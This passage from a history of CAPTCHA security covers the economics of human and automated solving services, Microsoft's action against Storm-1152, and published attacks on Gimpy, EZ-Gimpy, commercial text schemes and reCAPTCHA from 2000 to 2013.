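|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | $1 to $20 for distorted text | Motoyama and colleagues |
| 2023 | $0.40 to $1.39 for distorted text; $0.80 to $2.99 for reCAPTCHA v2 | *How Secure is Your Website* |
| 2026 | $0.10 to $5 across all types of test | Ousat and colleagues |

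The later price ranges include services that use software. For human labour alone, *ThermoCAPTCHA* reports a stable price of $1 to $4 per thousand. Antigate, which also traded as Anti-Captcha, charged $1 per thousand in 2010. Anti-Captcha now advertises prices from 50 cents, while Ousat and colleagues list it at $2 to $5.

The cost of an automated attempt is harder to estimate because it depends on what one includes. In 2010 Motoyama and colleagues tested a program that read reCAPTCHA's distorted words. On a laptop it needed 12 seconds per attempt and solved 17% of the late-2009 challenges. If the laptop drew 30 watts and electricity cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 1,000 attempts used 1.5 cents of electricity. If the laptop cost $1,000 and lasted three years, or about 91 cents a day, depreciation added about 13 cents.

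For 2026, Sivakorn and Gottlieb estimate that their reCAPTCHA v2 solver uses 10 to 15 joules per challenge. Even a session of 20 challenges would use 300 joules, so the electricity for 1,000 sessions would cost just over a cent. But a session took about 81 seconds, so a computer running one at a time would complete only 1,067 a day, and the machine would cost 86 cents per 1,000 sessions.

| Solver | Costs included | Cost per 1,000 attempts | Threshold if people charge $1 per 1,000 | Measured success rate |
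|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text, 2010 | Electricity | $0.015 | 1.5% | 17% |
| Distorted text, 2010 | Electricity and computer | $0.14 | 14% | 17% |
| reCAPTCHA v2 sessions, 2026 | Electricity | $0.0125 at most | 1.25% | 92.6% |
| reCAPTCHA v2 sessions, 2026 | Electricity and computer | $0.87 | 87% | 92.6% |

Both solvers clear the threshold with or without the computer's cost, but including it raises the threshold roughly ninefold in the first case and seventyfold in the second. An attacker who uses idle or hijacked machines faces the lower figure. Running several sessions at once on one computer would also cut the cost, while paying for fresh network addresses would raise it. The economic definition thus shifts the argument from percentages to costs, which can at least be measured. If *c* is greater than *h*, no success rate is high enough. *COGNITION* (2025) puts the cost of a correct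 answer from commercial multimodal models at under 10 cents for the easier kinds of test, but human workers charge a fraction of a cent.

The formula also leaves out the cost of writing the solver. In Motoyama and colleagues' example, a $10,000 program has to produce 20 million correct answers before it becomes cheaper than labour at 50 cents per thousand. This helps explain why the 2010 program did not displace the workers. reCAPTCHA's operator changed the challenges within weeks of the program becoming public, and the program's author did not update it. Mr. E had tried software and given it up as "a big waste of time".

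By 2023 prices suggested that this had changed. One service in *How Secure is Your Website* advertised that it used only software, and its fast, consistent response times supported the claim. It charged 80 cents per thousand for reCAPTCHA v2 and 60 cents for hCaptcha, while a competitor paid its workers $1 per thousand for image challenges. The software service solved most of the tests more than 80% of the time. Unless it was selling at a loss, *c*/*p* had fallen below the competitor's wages alone, and both schemes were broken in the economic sense. A listed price by itself is weaker evidence, since the same service quoted $2 for FunCaptcha, a puzzle test from the security company Arkose Labs, and then failed every attempt.

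### Storm-1152

In December 2023 Microsoft took legal action against Storm-1152, its name for a group in Vietnam that sold fake accounts and CAPTCHA answers. Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* says the group created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. On December 7 a federal court in New York authorised the company to seize the group's infrastructure in the United States. Microsoft took down a site that sold Outlook accounts and three that sold CAPTCHA answers (1stCAPTCHA, AnyCAPTCHA and NoneCAPTCHA). Buyers of the accounts included ransomware and extortion groups.

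If each of the alleged 750 million fake accounts took one challenge, the entire solving industry of 2010 would have needed about two years to supply the answers, based on Motoyama and colleagues' estimate of a million a day. But people may not have supplied them. According to Arkose Labs' *Microsoft targets CAPTCHA-cracking bot ring allegedly responsible for 750M fake accounts*, court documents describe a fleet of bots that obtained the tokens. Arkose Labs sells CAPTCHAs to Microsoft and helped build the case, so it isn't a neutral source, though admitting that bots were passing such tests doesn't make it look good.

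Microsoft says the group earned "millions of dollars". Even $10 million would be only 1.3 cents per account, so the accounts must have been cheap to make. Microsoft aimed to raise criminals' "cost of doing business", but it did not claim that it could shut the trade down for good, and it expected others to adapt.

### Whether every scheme was broken from the start

One could object that if cost is what matters, every CAPTCHA was broken from the day it appeared, because an attacker could always have hired people to solve it. Motoyama and colleagues accept much of this, writing that in an absolute sense CAPTCHAs "do not prevent large-scale automated site access", since a million answers cost as little as $1,000. Some customers can easily afford such prices. Trend Micro's *Abusing Web Services Using Automated CAPTCHA-Breaking Services and Residential Proxies* describes sellers on Poshmark, an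 online marketplace, who promote their shops with bots that need to solve CAPTCHAs. Successful sellers earn from a few hundred dollars to more than $1,000 a month, so a thousand answers for $2 would cost less than 1% of a $300 monthly income.

Paid workers could get past CAPTCHAs from the start, but the break-even formula gives the date when software could do so more cheaply than a person. The objection confuses the two. Until that date, every pass costs an attacker at least the price of a human answer. Motoyama and colleagues conclude that a CAPTCHA should be judged as a cost that reduces the attacker's profit.

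A study of one pharmaceutical spam campaign estimated that it earned about $0.00001 per e-mail. If a CAPTCHA answer costs a tenth of a cent, a new e-mail account has to send 100 messages to earn that back. If the provider closes the account sooner, the spammer loses money despite having passed the test. Abuse that earns less than a tenth of a cent per pass, such as spam comments on a blog with few readers, is not worth attempting. The cost also appears to have reduced the number of attackers, since Mr. E's solving service had thousands of customers but five to ten of them generated 75% of its traffic.

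This lets operators save their more expensive defences for visitors who have already paid to get in. Google, for example, began asking for confirmation by text message after several sign-ups from one network address. Gmail accounts had sold for about $8 per thousand on the underground market, and after the change they became hard to find at any price. The text messages were mainly responsible, but without a CAPTCHA in front of them Google would have had to send many more. Bursztein, Moscicki and colleagues still called CAPTCHAs "generally effective at stopping abuse" in *Easy Does It*. Bursztein and Moscicki worked for Google, and the paper presents two schemes the group had designed for the company, so the group had an interest in that view.

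The more a solver lowers the cost of a pass, the more it weakens this defence. Based on the figures for the 2026 reCAPTCHA v2 solver, an attacker who pays only for electricity spends at most about $0.0000135 per pass and would need to send two spam messages to cover it. An attacker who has to buy the computers and runs one session at a time on each would need to send 94, slightly fewer than the 100 a spammer needed in 2010.

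## Gimpy, EZ-Gimpy and the first distorted-text tests, 2000 to 2004

EZ-Gimpy, the distorted-word test that Yahoo put on its registration page in 2001, lasted a little over a year before researchers publicly broke it. Yahoo kept using it for nearly two more years.

### The tests Yahoo was offered

Udi Manber told the Carnegie Mellon group about chat-room advertising in September 2000. He also described programs that spam companies were writing to sign up for hundreds of free Yahoo e-mail accounts, according to *Up to the Challenge* (Robinson, 2002). Manuel Blum and his student Luis von Ahn responded with Gimpy, which shows a picture of about seven different words, warped and partly overlapping. To pass, a visitor has to type any three of them.

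In April 2002, Robinson reported in *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* that Manber hesitated to use Gimpy without more testing because he feared it would put off many of Yahoo's human customers. Yahoo chose a simpler version, EZ-Gimpy, which shows one warped word from a list of 561 against a grid, swirls or speckled noise. A third version, Gimpy-r, has no word list and shows four random letters over coloured patterns.

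The Carnegie Mellon group published the code and the word lists. Blum reasoned that if the test depended on a secret list, an attacker could break it by hacking into the computer that held the list. Publishing them also gave researchers as many practice images as they wanted.

In the same April article, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision specialist at Berkeley, predicted that he could defeat EZ-Gimpy fairly easily. He said of the full Gimpy, "I don't know how to solve it, yet." He considered writing programs to beat these tests a poor use of time, since a small change to the puzzle would make each program useless.

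### How the Berkeley program read a word

By September 2002 Malik and his student Greg Mori had a program that solved EZ-Gimpy. Their 2003 paper, *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, describes the finished method. It first proposes letters, then links those that could stand next to each other, and finally uses the word list to choose an answer.

To propose letters, the program traces the edges in the image and computes a shape context for selected edge points. A shape context summarises how the rest of an outline lies around one point. The program divides the area around the point into bins by distance and direction, with smaller bins near the point, and records which way the edges run in each bin. Because the bins are coarse, a bent or stretched letter produces much the same summary as an undistorted one.

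The program stores about 100 shape contexts for each of the 26 letters, taken from clean images. For a challenge image, it computes only 30 to 50. It takes them at points where the texture changes, because a patterned background has many edges that don't belong to any letter. Each point that resembles part of a stored letter counts as evidence for that letter at a particular position. The program keeps the 5 to 30 best-supported candidates for the next step.

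Many of these candidates are wrong. In an example on the web page *High Level Description*, the image shows the word "profit", but the "p" also matched an "o", and the gap between "p" and "r" looked a bit like a "u". The program therefore builds a graph, a network with a node for each candidate letter. It links two candidates if one is to the right of the other, without too much overlap or too wide a gap between them. Every path through the graph spells a string, but almost all the strings are nonsense.

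The program uses the word list to rule out nonsense strings. "Profit" contains the three-letter runs "pro", "rof", "ofi" and "fit", so the program keeps it only if all four occur in the graph. It then checks that the whole word forms a continuous path. This leaves between one and ten words, few enough for a slower comparison in which the program bends each stored letter to fit the image and measures how much bending it takes. It chooses the word with the lowest average score. In the example, "profit" scored 9.42 and the only other remaining word, "roll", scored 11.94.

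Mori and Malik generated 200 EZ-Gimpy images with the public code, used nine to adjust their program and tested it on the other 191. The program identified the right word in 158 of them, or 83%. Later writers usually quote 92%, which comes from a different method that looked for whole words instead of letters and got 176 of the same 191 right.

### Overlapping words and random letters

Mori and Malik had developed the whole-word method for the full Gimpy, where overlapping words make individual letters almost unreadable even for people. Their test images each contained ten words, some of them repeated, in five overlapping pairs. The first or last two letters of a word often remained clear, and the list of 411 words had only 128 different openings and 112 endings. Identifying an opening or ending cut the list to about 20 words, and matching word-sized shapes reduced it to about four. The program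 then guessed one word of a pair, erased the edges that matched it, and looked for the other word in what was left.

The program found three correct words in 33% of images, two or more in 75% and at least one in 92%. The 33% pass rate is about what one would expect if the program got each word right 70% of the time, since 0.7³ is 34%. But the test used only 24 images, and eight passes in 24 are compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 55%. Even 16% is above the thresholds of 0.01% to 5% that most authors use for counting a CAPTCHA as broken.

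Blum told Robinson he was delighted, particularly because the Berkeley program used a general technique. On their project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, Mori and Malik compare joining letters into a word to joining hands, feet, elbows and faces into a person. But the short word lists helped a great deal, because they let the program discard nearly every misreading without reading each letter correctly.

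Gimpy-r used four letters from a set of 19, which gave 130,321 possible answers, too many to compare with the image one by one. Moy, Jones and colleagues still solved it 78% of the time in 2004, using a program described in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*. The program cleared the background, drew boundaries midway between neighbouring letters and stretched each letter's area back into a rectangle, which undid most of the warping. It then measured the average distance that points on the letter's outline would have to move to match each stored letter, and picked the stored letter with the smallest average.

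That alone solved only 52% of the 564 images on which Moy and colleagues developed the program. They raised the rate on those images to 85% by adding rules for pairs of letters it often confused, such as checking for the small tail that distinguishes "q" from "g". On 736 new images from von Ahn the rate was 78%, and they attributed the drop to tuning the rules too closely to the first set. They also raised the record on EZ-Gimpy to 99%, with ten errors in 1,000 test images, by fitting small movable patches of every listed word to the challenge.

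### Six commercial schemes, one network

All of these programs were built around the Gimpy family. Chellapilla and Simard, at Microsoft, wanted a method they could adapt to different schemes with little extra work. In 2004, their paper *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* reported results for six commercial text tests, and Chellapilla and colleagues presented those results again the following year.

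For each scheme, the researchers labelled 2,500 challenges by hand. They used 1,600 to train a program to recognise letters, 200 to monitor the training, and the rest to test segmentation and recognition separately.

The recogniser was a convolutional neural network, a program that learns from examples to detect small visual patterns anywhere in an image. The researchers used the same design for every scheme and only retrained it on that scheme's letters. Segmentation took most of the programming because each scheme needed its own routine, but the routines were simple. A typical one turned the picture black and white, removed thin lines and kept the connected blobs that were about the size of a letter. The researchers did not use word lists, even for EZ-Gimpy.

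A challenge counts as solved only if the program finds all the letters and then reads every one correctly. If *s* is the share of challenges that it segments correctly, *r* its accuracy on a single letter and *n* the number of letters, then

success rate = *s* × *r*^*n*.

For Mailblocks, an e-mail service that used seven-character challenges, the formula gives 0.888 × 0.959^7, or 66.2%. When challenges vary in length, as Google's do, *n* is the average number of characters.

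| Scheme | Average length | Segmentation rate | Accuracy per letter | All letters right, once segmented | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 7 | 88.8% | 95.9% | 75% | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 5 | 95.4% | 87.1% | 50% | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, version 2 | 5 | 58.4% | 95.2% | 78% | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 4.8 | 56.2% | 90.3% | 61% | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 6.23 | 16.6% | 82.3% | 30% | 4.9% |
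| Google | 6.5 | 10.2% | 89.3% | 48% | 4.9% |

The Gimpy-r experiment can be used to test the formula's assumption that errors are independent, because Moy and colleagues counted correct answers for both individual letters and whole challenges. Their finished program separated the letters in 553 of 564 images and read 2,131 of the 2,212 letters correctly. From these figures, the formula predicts a success rate of 84.5%, and the program solved 84.9%. Before the extra rules were added, the prediction was 51.5% and the result 52.1%. The assumption therefore worked well for Gimpy-r, but it may not have held for Google's scheme, where neighbouring letters often touched.

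Chellapilla and Simard concluded that most errors came from segmentation. Their figures support this for four of the six schemes. On Google's test, the program failed 90% of challenges because of bad segmentation and only another 5% because it misread letters. But on Mailblocks, segmentation caused failures in 11% of challenges and misreading in another 23%, and on Register.com misreading caused nearly all the failures. Misreading can cause this many failures because even a small error rate per letter adds up over a whole string.

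Segmentation explains why some schemes held up so much better than others. With perfect segmentation, the same network would have solved Google's test 48% of the time, about as often as it solved Register.com's. Google only warped its text, adding no lines or background, but the letters were so close together that a simple routine could seldom separate them.

### Why reading single letters could no longer protect a test

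A designer might have responded by distorting each letter more. If a program always finds the letters in an eight-letter test, the distortion would have to hold the program's accuracy below 32% per letter to meet Microsoft's target of a success rate under 0.01%, since 0.316^8 is about 0.0001. People would still have to read 98.7% of the letters correctly to pass the whole test 90% of the time.

In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, the Microsoft group compared people with a neural network at reading single characters. The 44 participants, all employees of a large software company, saw each character in a box, so they didn't have to work out where it was. Each of the seven experiments varied one kind of distortion or clutter, from mild to unreadable. For each setting, the group trained the network on 90,000 characters and tested it on 10,000 more.

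In all seven of Chellapilla and colleagues' tests, the network did at least as well as people. Both scored close to 100% at mild settings, and people usually failed first as the distortion grew. When the researchers added ripples about as wide as a letter's strokes, people did poorly at the third and fourth of four levels. The network stayed above 99.5% at the third and above 96% at the fourth. Thick arcs drawn across the letters reduced the network's accuracy more than any other distortion did, but people still did worse. At the highest density, the network read about 66% of characters, even though the arcs covered much of each letter.

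The comparison favoured the network in some respects. It had been trained on tens of thousands of examples of the exact distortion it faced, all in one typeface, while the people had no comparable practice. But an attacker could train a network the same way, and a website cannot expect its visitors to practise. The result therefore ruled out the common distortions as a defence, though it did not show that computers had become better than people at reading in general.

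That left segmentation, which Chellapilla and Simard give several reasons for considering harder for a program than naming a letter. The program has to try many positions in the image and recognize when there is no letter at one. Training it to do this is difficult because non-letters vary far more than letters do. Errors also multiply the possibilities. If a program finds 20 plausible letters and only eight are real, there are 125,970 ways to choose eight.

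Microsoft applied this to the registration test for Hotmail, its e-mail service. The new design scattered arcs among the characters so that a recogniser would mistake pieces of arc for letters. Chellapilla and colleagues expected their earlier segmentation routines to fail on it. They outlined a better attack that would run the recogniser at every position and choose the most probable string, but they had no results for it, so they had not yet shown how strong the design was.

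They also called the new tests easy for people, citing a study in which 38 participants read more than 91% of characters correctly on one design and more than 89% on a more cluttered one. If errors were independent, someone who reads 91% of characters correctly would pass an eight-character challenge only 47% of the time. The true pass rate was probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in the hardest images, but the study did not show that people would pass nine challenges in ten.

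Designers nevertheless adopted the principle, and many later pushed letters together until they touched. In 2014, Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues described it as well established that a text CAPTCHA's strength depended on how hard it was to separate the letters, a step called segmentation.

### Dating EZ-Gimpy and its replacement

Yahoo deployed EZ-Gimpy in September 2001, according to KDnuggets' *Bot administers automated Turing Test* (2001), an October 21 news item that dates the launch to the previous month. An Associated Press report by Crissey (2002) also gives the year as 2001.

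On November 7, 2002, Robinson reported that a program Mori and Malik had written by September solved more than 80% of EZ-Gimpy challenges and about 20% of full Gimpy ones. By November 15, Mori had posted the program's answers to individual full Gimpy images in *Results on Gimpy* (2002). The scheme had lasted about 12 months before the solver worked and 14 before it was reported.

Henry Baird and Monica Chew had broken it before Mori and Malik. Robinson mentions their program, adapted from OCR software, which solved about 20% of challenges. It always gave the same answer to the same image, so Yahoo could have run the program itself and withheld the challenges it solved. The Berkeley program chose its sample points at random, so it could fail on an image once and solve it the next time, which made this filtering much less useful. By Microsoft's 0.01% target, blind guessing was enough to break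 the scheme from the day it was deployed.

The date of the first abuse is unclear. Manber told Robinson in spring 2002 that account abuse at Yahoo had kept increasing after the company introduced the test. He did not know whether the abusers were solving the challenges or bypassing them, and some companies seemed to employ people who spent hours a day opening accounts. Crissey reported that by December, von Ahn knew of programs that filled in the forms and sent the challenges to people.

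At about the same time, Ari Juels of the security company RSA told Crissey that he had designed a program that passed AltaVista's older filter once in 500 tries. That 0.2% success rate is a break by the 0.01% standard but not by the 1% one. Juels argued that a program making 10,000 attempts a second would still get through 20 times a second.

Mori and Malik wrote that Yahoo could no longer use EZ-Gimpy to screen out programs, but Yahoo kept using it until it was replaced in August 2004, according to Chellapilla and Simard, who elsewhere in their paper label the new version "after Sept'04". EZ-Gimpy was thus in use for about 35 months, two and a half times as long as it had been when the break was published.

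The replacement dropped the word list, mixed letters with digits and used connected lines and arcs as clutter. That December, about four months after it appeared, Chellapilla and Simard reported at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, that they could solve it 45.7% of the time. They needed only new training examples and a slightly altered version of the segmentation routine they had written for Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA, although Malik had expected a change of puzzle to make a solver useless.

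Yahoo's switch from EZ-Gimpy to the new test cut the best published success rate by more than half. The Microsoft program did better on the new test than on EZ-Gimpy, which it solved 34.4% of the time, but it ignored EZ-Gimpy's greatest weakness, the word list. Programs that used the list solved EZ-Gimpy 92% and 99% of the time.

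## Commercial text schemes and reCAPTCHA, 2004 to 2018

After 2004, large websites designed their text CAPTCHAs to keep programs from finding the letters. By 2011 researchers had beaten most of these designs, usually by exploiting some regularity in how an operator drew its challenges. Google's own test and reCAPTCHA, a separate service that Google bought in 2009, lasted longest. In December 2013 a Google team reported a neural network that read reCAPTCHA's words almost perfectly without separating the letters first.

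### Arcs, lines and crowded letters

In 2007 the three big providers of free e-mail hid the boundaries between letters in their CAPTCHAs in different ways. Microsoft scattered arcs among the characters as false letters. Yahoo ran slanting lines through the characters, and Google crowded them together until many touched. That November the programming blog Coding Horror called the three tests "unbreakable".

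Yan and El Ahmad, two researchers at Newcastle University, developed an attack on Microsoft's CAPTCHA in the summer of 2007. They write in *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (2008) that they told the company in September and, at its request, kept the attack confidential until April 10, 2008.

Microsoft had used versions of this test since 2002. Each challenge showed eight capital letters and digits with three kinds of arc. Thick arcs stood between the characters and thin ones crossed them. Arcs in the background colour cut cracks through the characters. The attack program closed the cracks and then filled each connected patch of dark pixels with its own colour, like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program. A patch could be a character, an arc, or several of these joined together.

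The program could easily tell arcs from letters because arcs usually contained fewer pixels, tended to lie above or below the line of text, and never enclosed a hole as "A", "B" or "8" does. Microsoft had kept the thick arcs from touching the letters so that people could still read them, but this also made the two easier for a program to separate. Because every challenge had exactly eight characters, the program could work out how many were still joined, and it cut those patches into pieces of equal width.

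Yan and El Ahmad tried the attack on 500 challenges that they had not used in designing it. It separated all eight characters in 92% of them, taking about 80 milliseconds per challenge. They estimated the overall success rate without running a recogniser, using the 95% accuracy per letter that Microsoft's own researchers had reported. This gave 0.92 × 0.95^8, or 61%. The true figure may have been higher, since the live test distorted its letters less than Microsoft's experiments had. Even a recogniser that read each letter correctly only half the time would have solved about 0.36% of challenges, 36 times the target of 0.01%.

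A variant of the attack separated the letters in 77% of Yahoo's challenges, for an estimated success rate of 60%. In March 2008, Yahoo replaced that test with one that crowded the letters together and varied their number. The width of the text was still a good guide to the number of letters, and the researchers estimated that they could solve 26% of the new challenges. Google's crowded letters resisted the attack best. The colour-filling step separated the letters in 12 of 100 challenges, where gaps happened to remain, which implies a success rate of 8.7%. Google appeared to have fixed this weakness by the time the paper went to press.

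Yan and El Ahmad doubted that one segmentation attack could work on all text CAPTCHAs, because hundreds of designs existed. They considered crowding the most promising defence, and operators evidently agreed. By the time Bursztein and colleagues described the main schemes for their 2010 study of human accuracy, Microsoft had joined Yahoo and Google in making letters touch, and eBay and the Chinese search engine Baidu were overlapping theirs.

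### The bots of 2008

In January 2008 a Russian group claimed it could solve Yahoo's CAPTCHA about 35% of the time. The next month the security company Websense described bots that ran on hijacked computers and opened accounts at Hotmail and Gmail. Each bot sent its challenge to a remote server and used the answer that came back.

Reported success rates vary a good deal. For Hotmail, Virus Bulletin's *Live Mail CAPTCHA system bypassed* (2008) gives around 35%, but Microsoft's blog post *Websense reports on breaking Hotmail's CAPTCHA* quotes a Websense finding that one sign-up in every eight to ten succeeded. For Gmail, Virus Bulletin's *Gmail CAPTCHA cracked* (2008) reports one in five, and Tom's Hardware's *Hackers Crack Gmail's CAPTCHA* cites a rate of 20% to 30% from the security company MessageLabs.

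None of these figures comes from a test against known answers. The rate of one in eight to ten is for completed sign-ups, and a sign-up can fail for reasons other than a misread word. More seriously, nobody outside the operation could see what happened on the server. Yan and El Ahmad pointed out that cheap labour might have supplied the Hotmail answers, and that no one had published any detail of an automated attack.

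Google thought people were solving the CAPTCHAs for bogus accounts. In The Register's *Russian serfs paid $3 a day to break CAPTCHAs* (2008), Google engineer Brad Taylor said that the accounts appeared in patterns that matched human schedules, such as when people left work in particular places. He conceded that bots might be filling in the forms and sending only the puzzles to people. Websense had itself found Russian instructions telling paid solvers never to type random characters.

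The success rates and the speed of the Hotmail answers suggest that the bots used software. The human solving services that Motoyama and colleagues tested in 2009 and 2010 answered at least 80% of challenges correctly. A bot using such workers would succeed more than one time in five, unless the site also rejected most sign-ups for other reasons. The Hotmail answers took about six seconds on average, while half of those from the later human services took more than 14. This evidence is indirect, and a mixture of software and human labour could explain all of it.

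Spam statistics are also inconclusive. MessageLabs found that Gmail's share of spam doubled from 1.3% in January 2008 to 2.6% in February, and Tom's Hardware linked the increase to the break. But webmail accounts sent only 4.6% of all spam, and Yahoo accounted for 88.7% of that, so Gmail's 2.6% must be a share of webmail spam, or only about 0.12% of all spam.

The date of the first abuse is unclear. Tom's Hardware says attackers first broke the Yahoo and Hotmail tests in July 2007, months before the attacks made headlines. Microsoft later revised the Hotmail test, but Websense reported that the bots had adapted again, according to Computerworld. Softpedia says bots passed the revised test once in every five to eight attempts, and that each attempt took 20 to 25 seconds. It concludes that a bot could open an account in one to two minutes, but its figures give 100 to 200 seconds.

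### Words that software had misread

Luis von Ahn and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon launched reCAPTCHA in 2007 to make use of the effort people spent on CAPTCHAs. Visitors who solved its challenges also helped transcribe old books and newspapers.

*reCAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) explains how the system chose its words. Two text-recognition programs read each scanned page, and the system marked a word as suspicious if the programs disagreed about it or if it was not in an English dictionary. The system then paired this unknown word with a control word whose answer it already had, distorted both and showed them in random order. A visitor who typed the control word correctly passed, and the system counted their other answer as a vote on the unknown word. If the first three visitors agreed with one another and disagreed with both programs, the unknown word became a control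 word for later challenges.

Both programs had therefore misread every control word. Having more than 100,000 of these words kept the chance of a lucky guess below Microsoft's 0.01% target. In its first year the system collected answers to 1.2 billion challenges and transcribed 440 million words. On a sample of 24,080 words from old *New York Times* articles, it got 99.1% right, compared with 83.5% for ordinary text recognition.

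The design also meant that breaking the CAPTCHA would once again advance AI. Control words made up about 4% of the words in scanned books, so a program that could read half of them would let recognition software read another 2% of all the words. The group expected this to be hard because the words had faded with age and picked up noise in scanning, which made their distortions more varied than computer-generated ones. The group rebuilt several earlier attack programs, including Mori and Malik's, and all of them failed on every reCAPTCHA challenge.

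On December 15, 2009, a blog post reported a reCAPTCHA solver by Jonathan Wilkins. Motoyama and colleagues ran it at its default settings, and it solved 30% of 100 challenges from early 2008 and 18% of 100 from late 2009. People solved 75% to 90% of the same kinds of challenge. reCAPTCHA's marking helped the program somewhat, because by default it forgave one wrong letter in the control word. By January 24, 2010, reCAPTCHA was showing different images, but another developer was already offering a program for the current version for $6,500. Motoyama and colleagues did not buy or test that program.

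### Decaptcha, 2011

Researchers had mostly written a separate attack for each scheme until Bursztein and colleagues built Decaptcha, a general tool with interchangeable routines that they could combine to attack a new scheme. They collected 11,000 challenges from each of 15 popular schemes and paid people to label them.

Decaptcha works in five stages:

1. Preprocessing removes the background and turns the image black and white.
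2. Segmentation divides the image into letters, by default with the colour-filling method that Yan and El Ahmad had used.
3. Post-segmentation scales the pieces to the same size.
4. Recognition names each letter by comparing it with labelled examples.
5. Post-processing corrects the answer where possible, for example with a spell-checker if the scheme uses real words.

For each scheme, the researchers trained the recogniser on 500 challenges and tested the whole program on 1,000 new ones. The program could skip challenges, so the table gives the share it attempted, the share of attempts it got right, and the product of the two.

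| Scheme | Main obstacle to segmentation | Attempted | Correct when attempted | Share of all challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaupload | Joined letters | not given | 93% | not given |
| Captcha.net | Background | 96% | 73% | 70% |
| NIH | Background | 87% | 72% | 63% |
| Blizzard | Background | 75% | 70% | 53% |
| Authorize.net | Background | 84% | 66% | 55% |
| eBay | Joined digits | 95% | 43% | 41% |
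| Reddit | Background | 71% | 42% | 30% |
| Slashdot | Lines | 52% | 35% | 18% |
| Wikipedia | not given | 57% | 25% | 14% |
| Digg | Lines | 86% | 20% | 17% |
| CNN | Lines | 50% | 16% | 8% |
| Baidu | Joined letters | 98% | 5% | 5% |
| Skyrock | Background | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Google | Joined letters | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| reCAPTCHA | Joined letters | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Bursztein and colleagues counted a scheme as broken if their solver got at least 1% of its attempts right, and 13 of the 15 schemes met that threshold. If the rate were calculated over every challenge shown, Skyrock would fall below 1%, leaving 12.

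Among schemes that joined their letters, Decaptcha's accuracy ranged from 93% on Megaupload to zero on Google, the highest and lowest results in the table. The difference came from other clues in each scheme. eBay always used six digits of roughly equal width, so Decaptcha could guess where to separate them even without a visible gap. Slashdot used English words, and spell-checking raised Decaptcha's accuracy there from 24% to 35%. *The robustness of a new CAPTCHA*, by El Ahmad, Yan and Marshall, describes another attack on Megaupload, which separated its joined letters correctly 78% of the time.

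Google and reCAPTCHA varied the number of letters and their widths, so the program had no basis for guessing. The result applied only to the versions then in use, since earlier programs had already solved some older Google and reCAPTCHA images. Bursztein and colleagues suggested that future programs should recognise letters without segmenting the image.

Decaptcha took at least a year to build, but because its approach was general, breaking the last three schemes, CNN, Megaupload and Reddit, took less than three hours in total and needed no new algorithm. Some operators responded, and Digg had switched to reCAPTCHA by the time The Register's *Popular CAPTCHAs easily defeated* covered the study.

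### Reading a word without dividing it

The network that read reCAPTCHA almost perfectly came from a Google project to improve its maps by reading house numbers in Street View photographs. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a network that takes in the pixels and outputs the whole number at once.

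The network produces a set of probabilities for how many digits there are, and another set for the digit in each position. Every one of these judgements draws on the entire image, so no separate step has to find where one digit stops and the next begins. The probability of a complete answer is

P(answer) = P(length) × P(first digit) × P(second digit) × …

In one of the paper's idealised examples, the network assigns a 90% probability to a number having three digits and 90% to each digit in "175", so that reading scores 0.9^4, or 66%. The edge of a door might look like a fourth digit, but the best four-digit reading, "1751", scores only 1.3%. The network learns to estimate these probabilities from labelled images. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks with many layers did much better than shallow ones. They suggested that the early layers learn to separate the digits and the later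 ones to identify them.

The best version correctly read 96% of the house numbers in a public collection. The team also trained a similar network on millions of images from reCAPTCHA's hardest category, each with up to eight characters. It correctly read 99.8% of 100,000 other images from that category. For an eight-letter word, this would mean misreading about one letter in 4,000.

The test was easier than a live challenge in some ways. The network saw one word at a time, already cropped from the pair. Its makers also ran the service that supplied the text, while an outsider would have had to collect and label the training images. But the cheapest solving service in 2010 charged $1 per thousand, so a million labels would have cost about $1,000, though many would have been wrong. The paper describes the text as synthetic, so the faded print that von Ahn and colleagues relied on in 2008 may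 have mattered little by then.

AI did advance as hoped, but the research unexpectedly came from Google, reCAPTCHA's operator, rather than from attackers. Google used its neural network for reading house numbers to transcribe close to 100 million street numbers.

Goodfellow and colleagues, who included members of the reCAPTCHA team, denied that their result made the service less effective. They described reCAPTCHA as a "risk analysis engine" that used many cues besides the typed answer. But they accepted that distorted text was now much less useful as a test on its own.

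### What crowding cost human readers

Crowding also made the tests harder for people. In Google's version, "cl" could look like "d" and "rn" like "m". In 2007 Yan and El Ahmad judged that 6% of Google's challenges contained such ambiguities and were barely usable. These ambiguities were rare in Yahoo's older test but appeared in about 10% of challenges after Yahoo began crowding letters in March 2008.

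In 2014 Bursztein and colleagues published an experiment in which they varied one feature at a time in their own CAPTCHAs and paid workers to read them. Accuracy stayed around 90% to 95% as long as the letters did no more than touch, but dropped sharply once they overlapped at all. Up to three thin lines did not reduce accuracy, and each further line lowered it by about six percentage points.

Published human success rates for real tests also fell and then recovered:

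| Test | Human success rate | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, first year | 96.1% | Ordinary visitors (von Ahn and colleagues) |
| reCAPTCHA, 2008 and 2009 versions | 75% to 90% | Paid workers (Motoyama and colleagues) |
| reCAPTCHA, 2010 study | 72% to 75% | Paid workers (Bursztein and colleagues) |
| Google's own test, before September 2013 | 88.6% | Ordinary visitors (Bursztein and colleagues) |
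| Google's own test, from September 2013 | 95.3% | Ordinary visitors (Bursztein and colleagues) |

Human accuracy on reCAPTCHA probably fell less than it seems. A visitor only had to get the control word right, while the 2010 study judged answers by whether people agreed, presumably on both words. If people read each word independently, a 75% success rate on pairs corresponds to about 87% on single words. That is still nine points below the early figure, but paid workers may have taken less care than visitors who wanted to get into a site.

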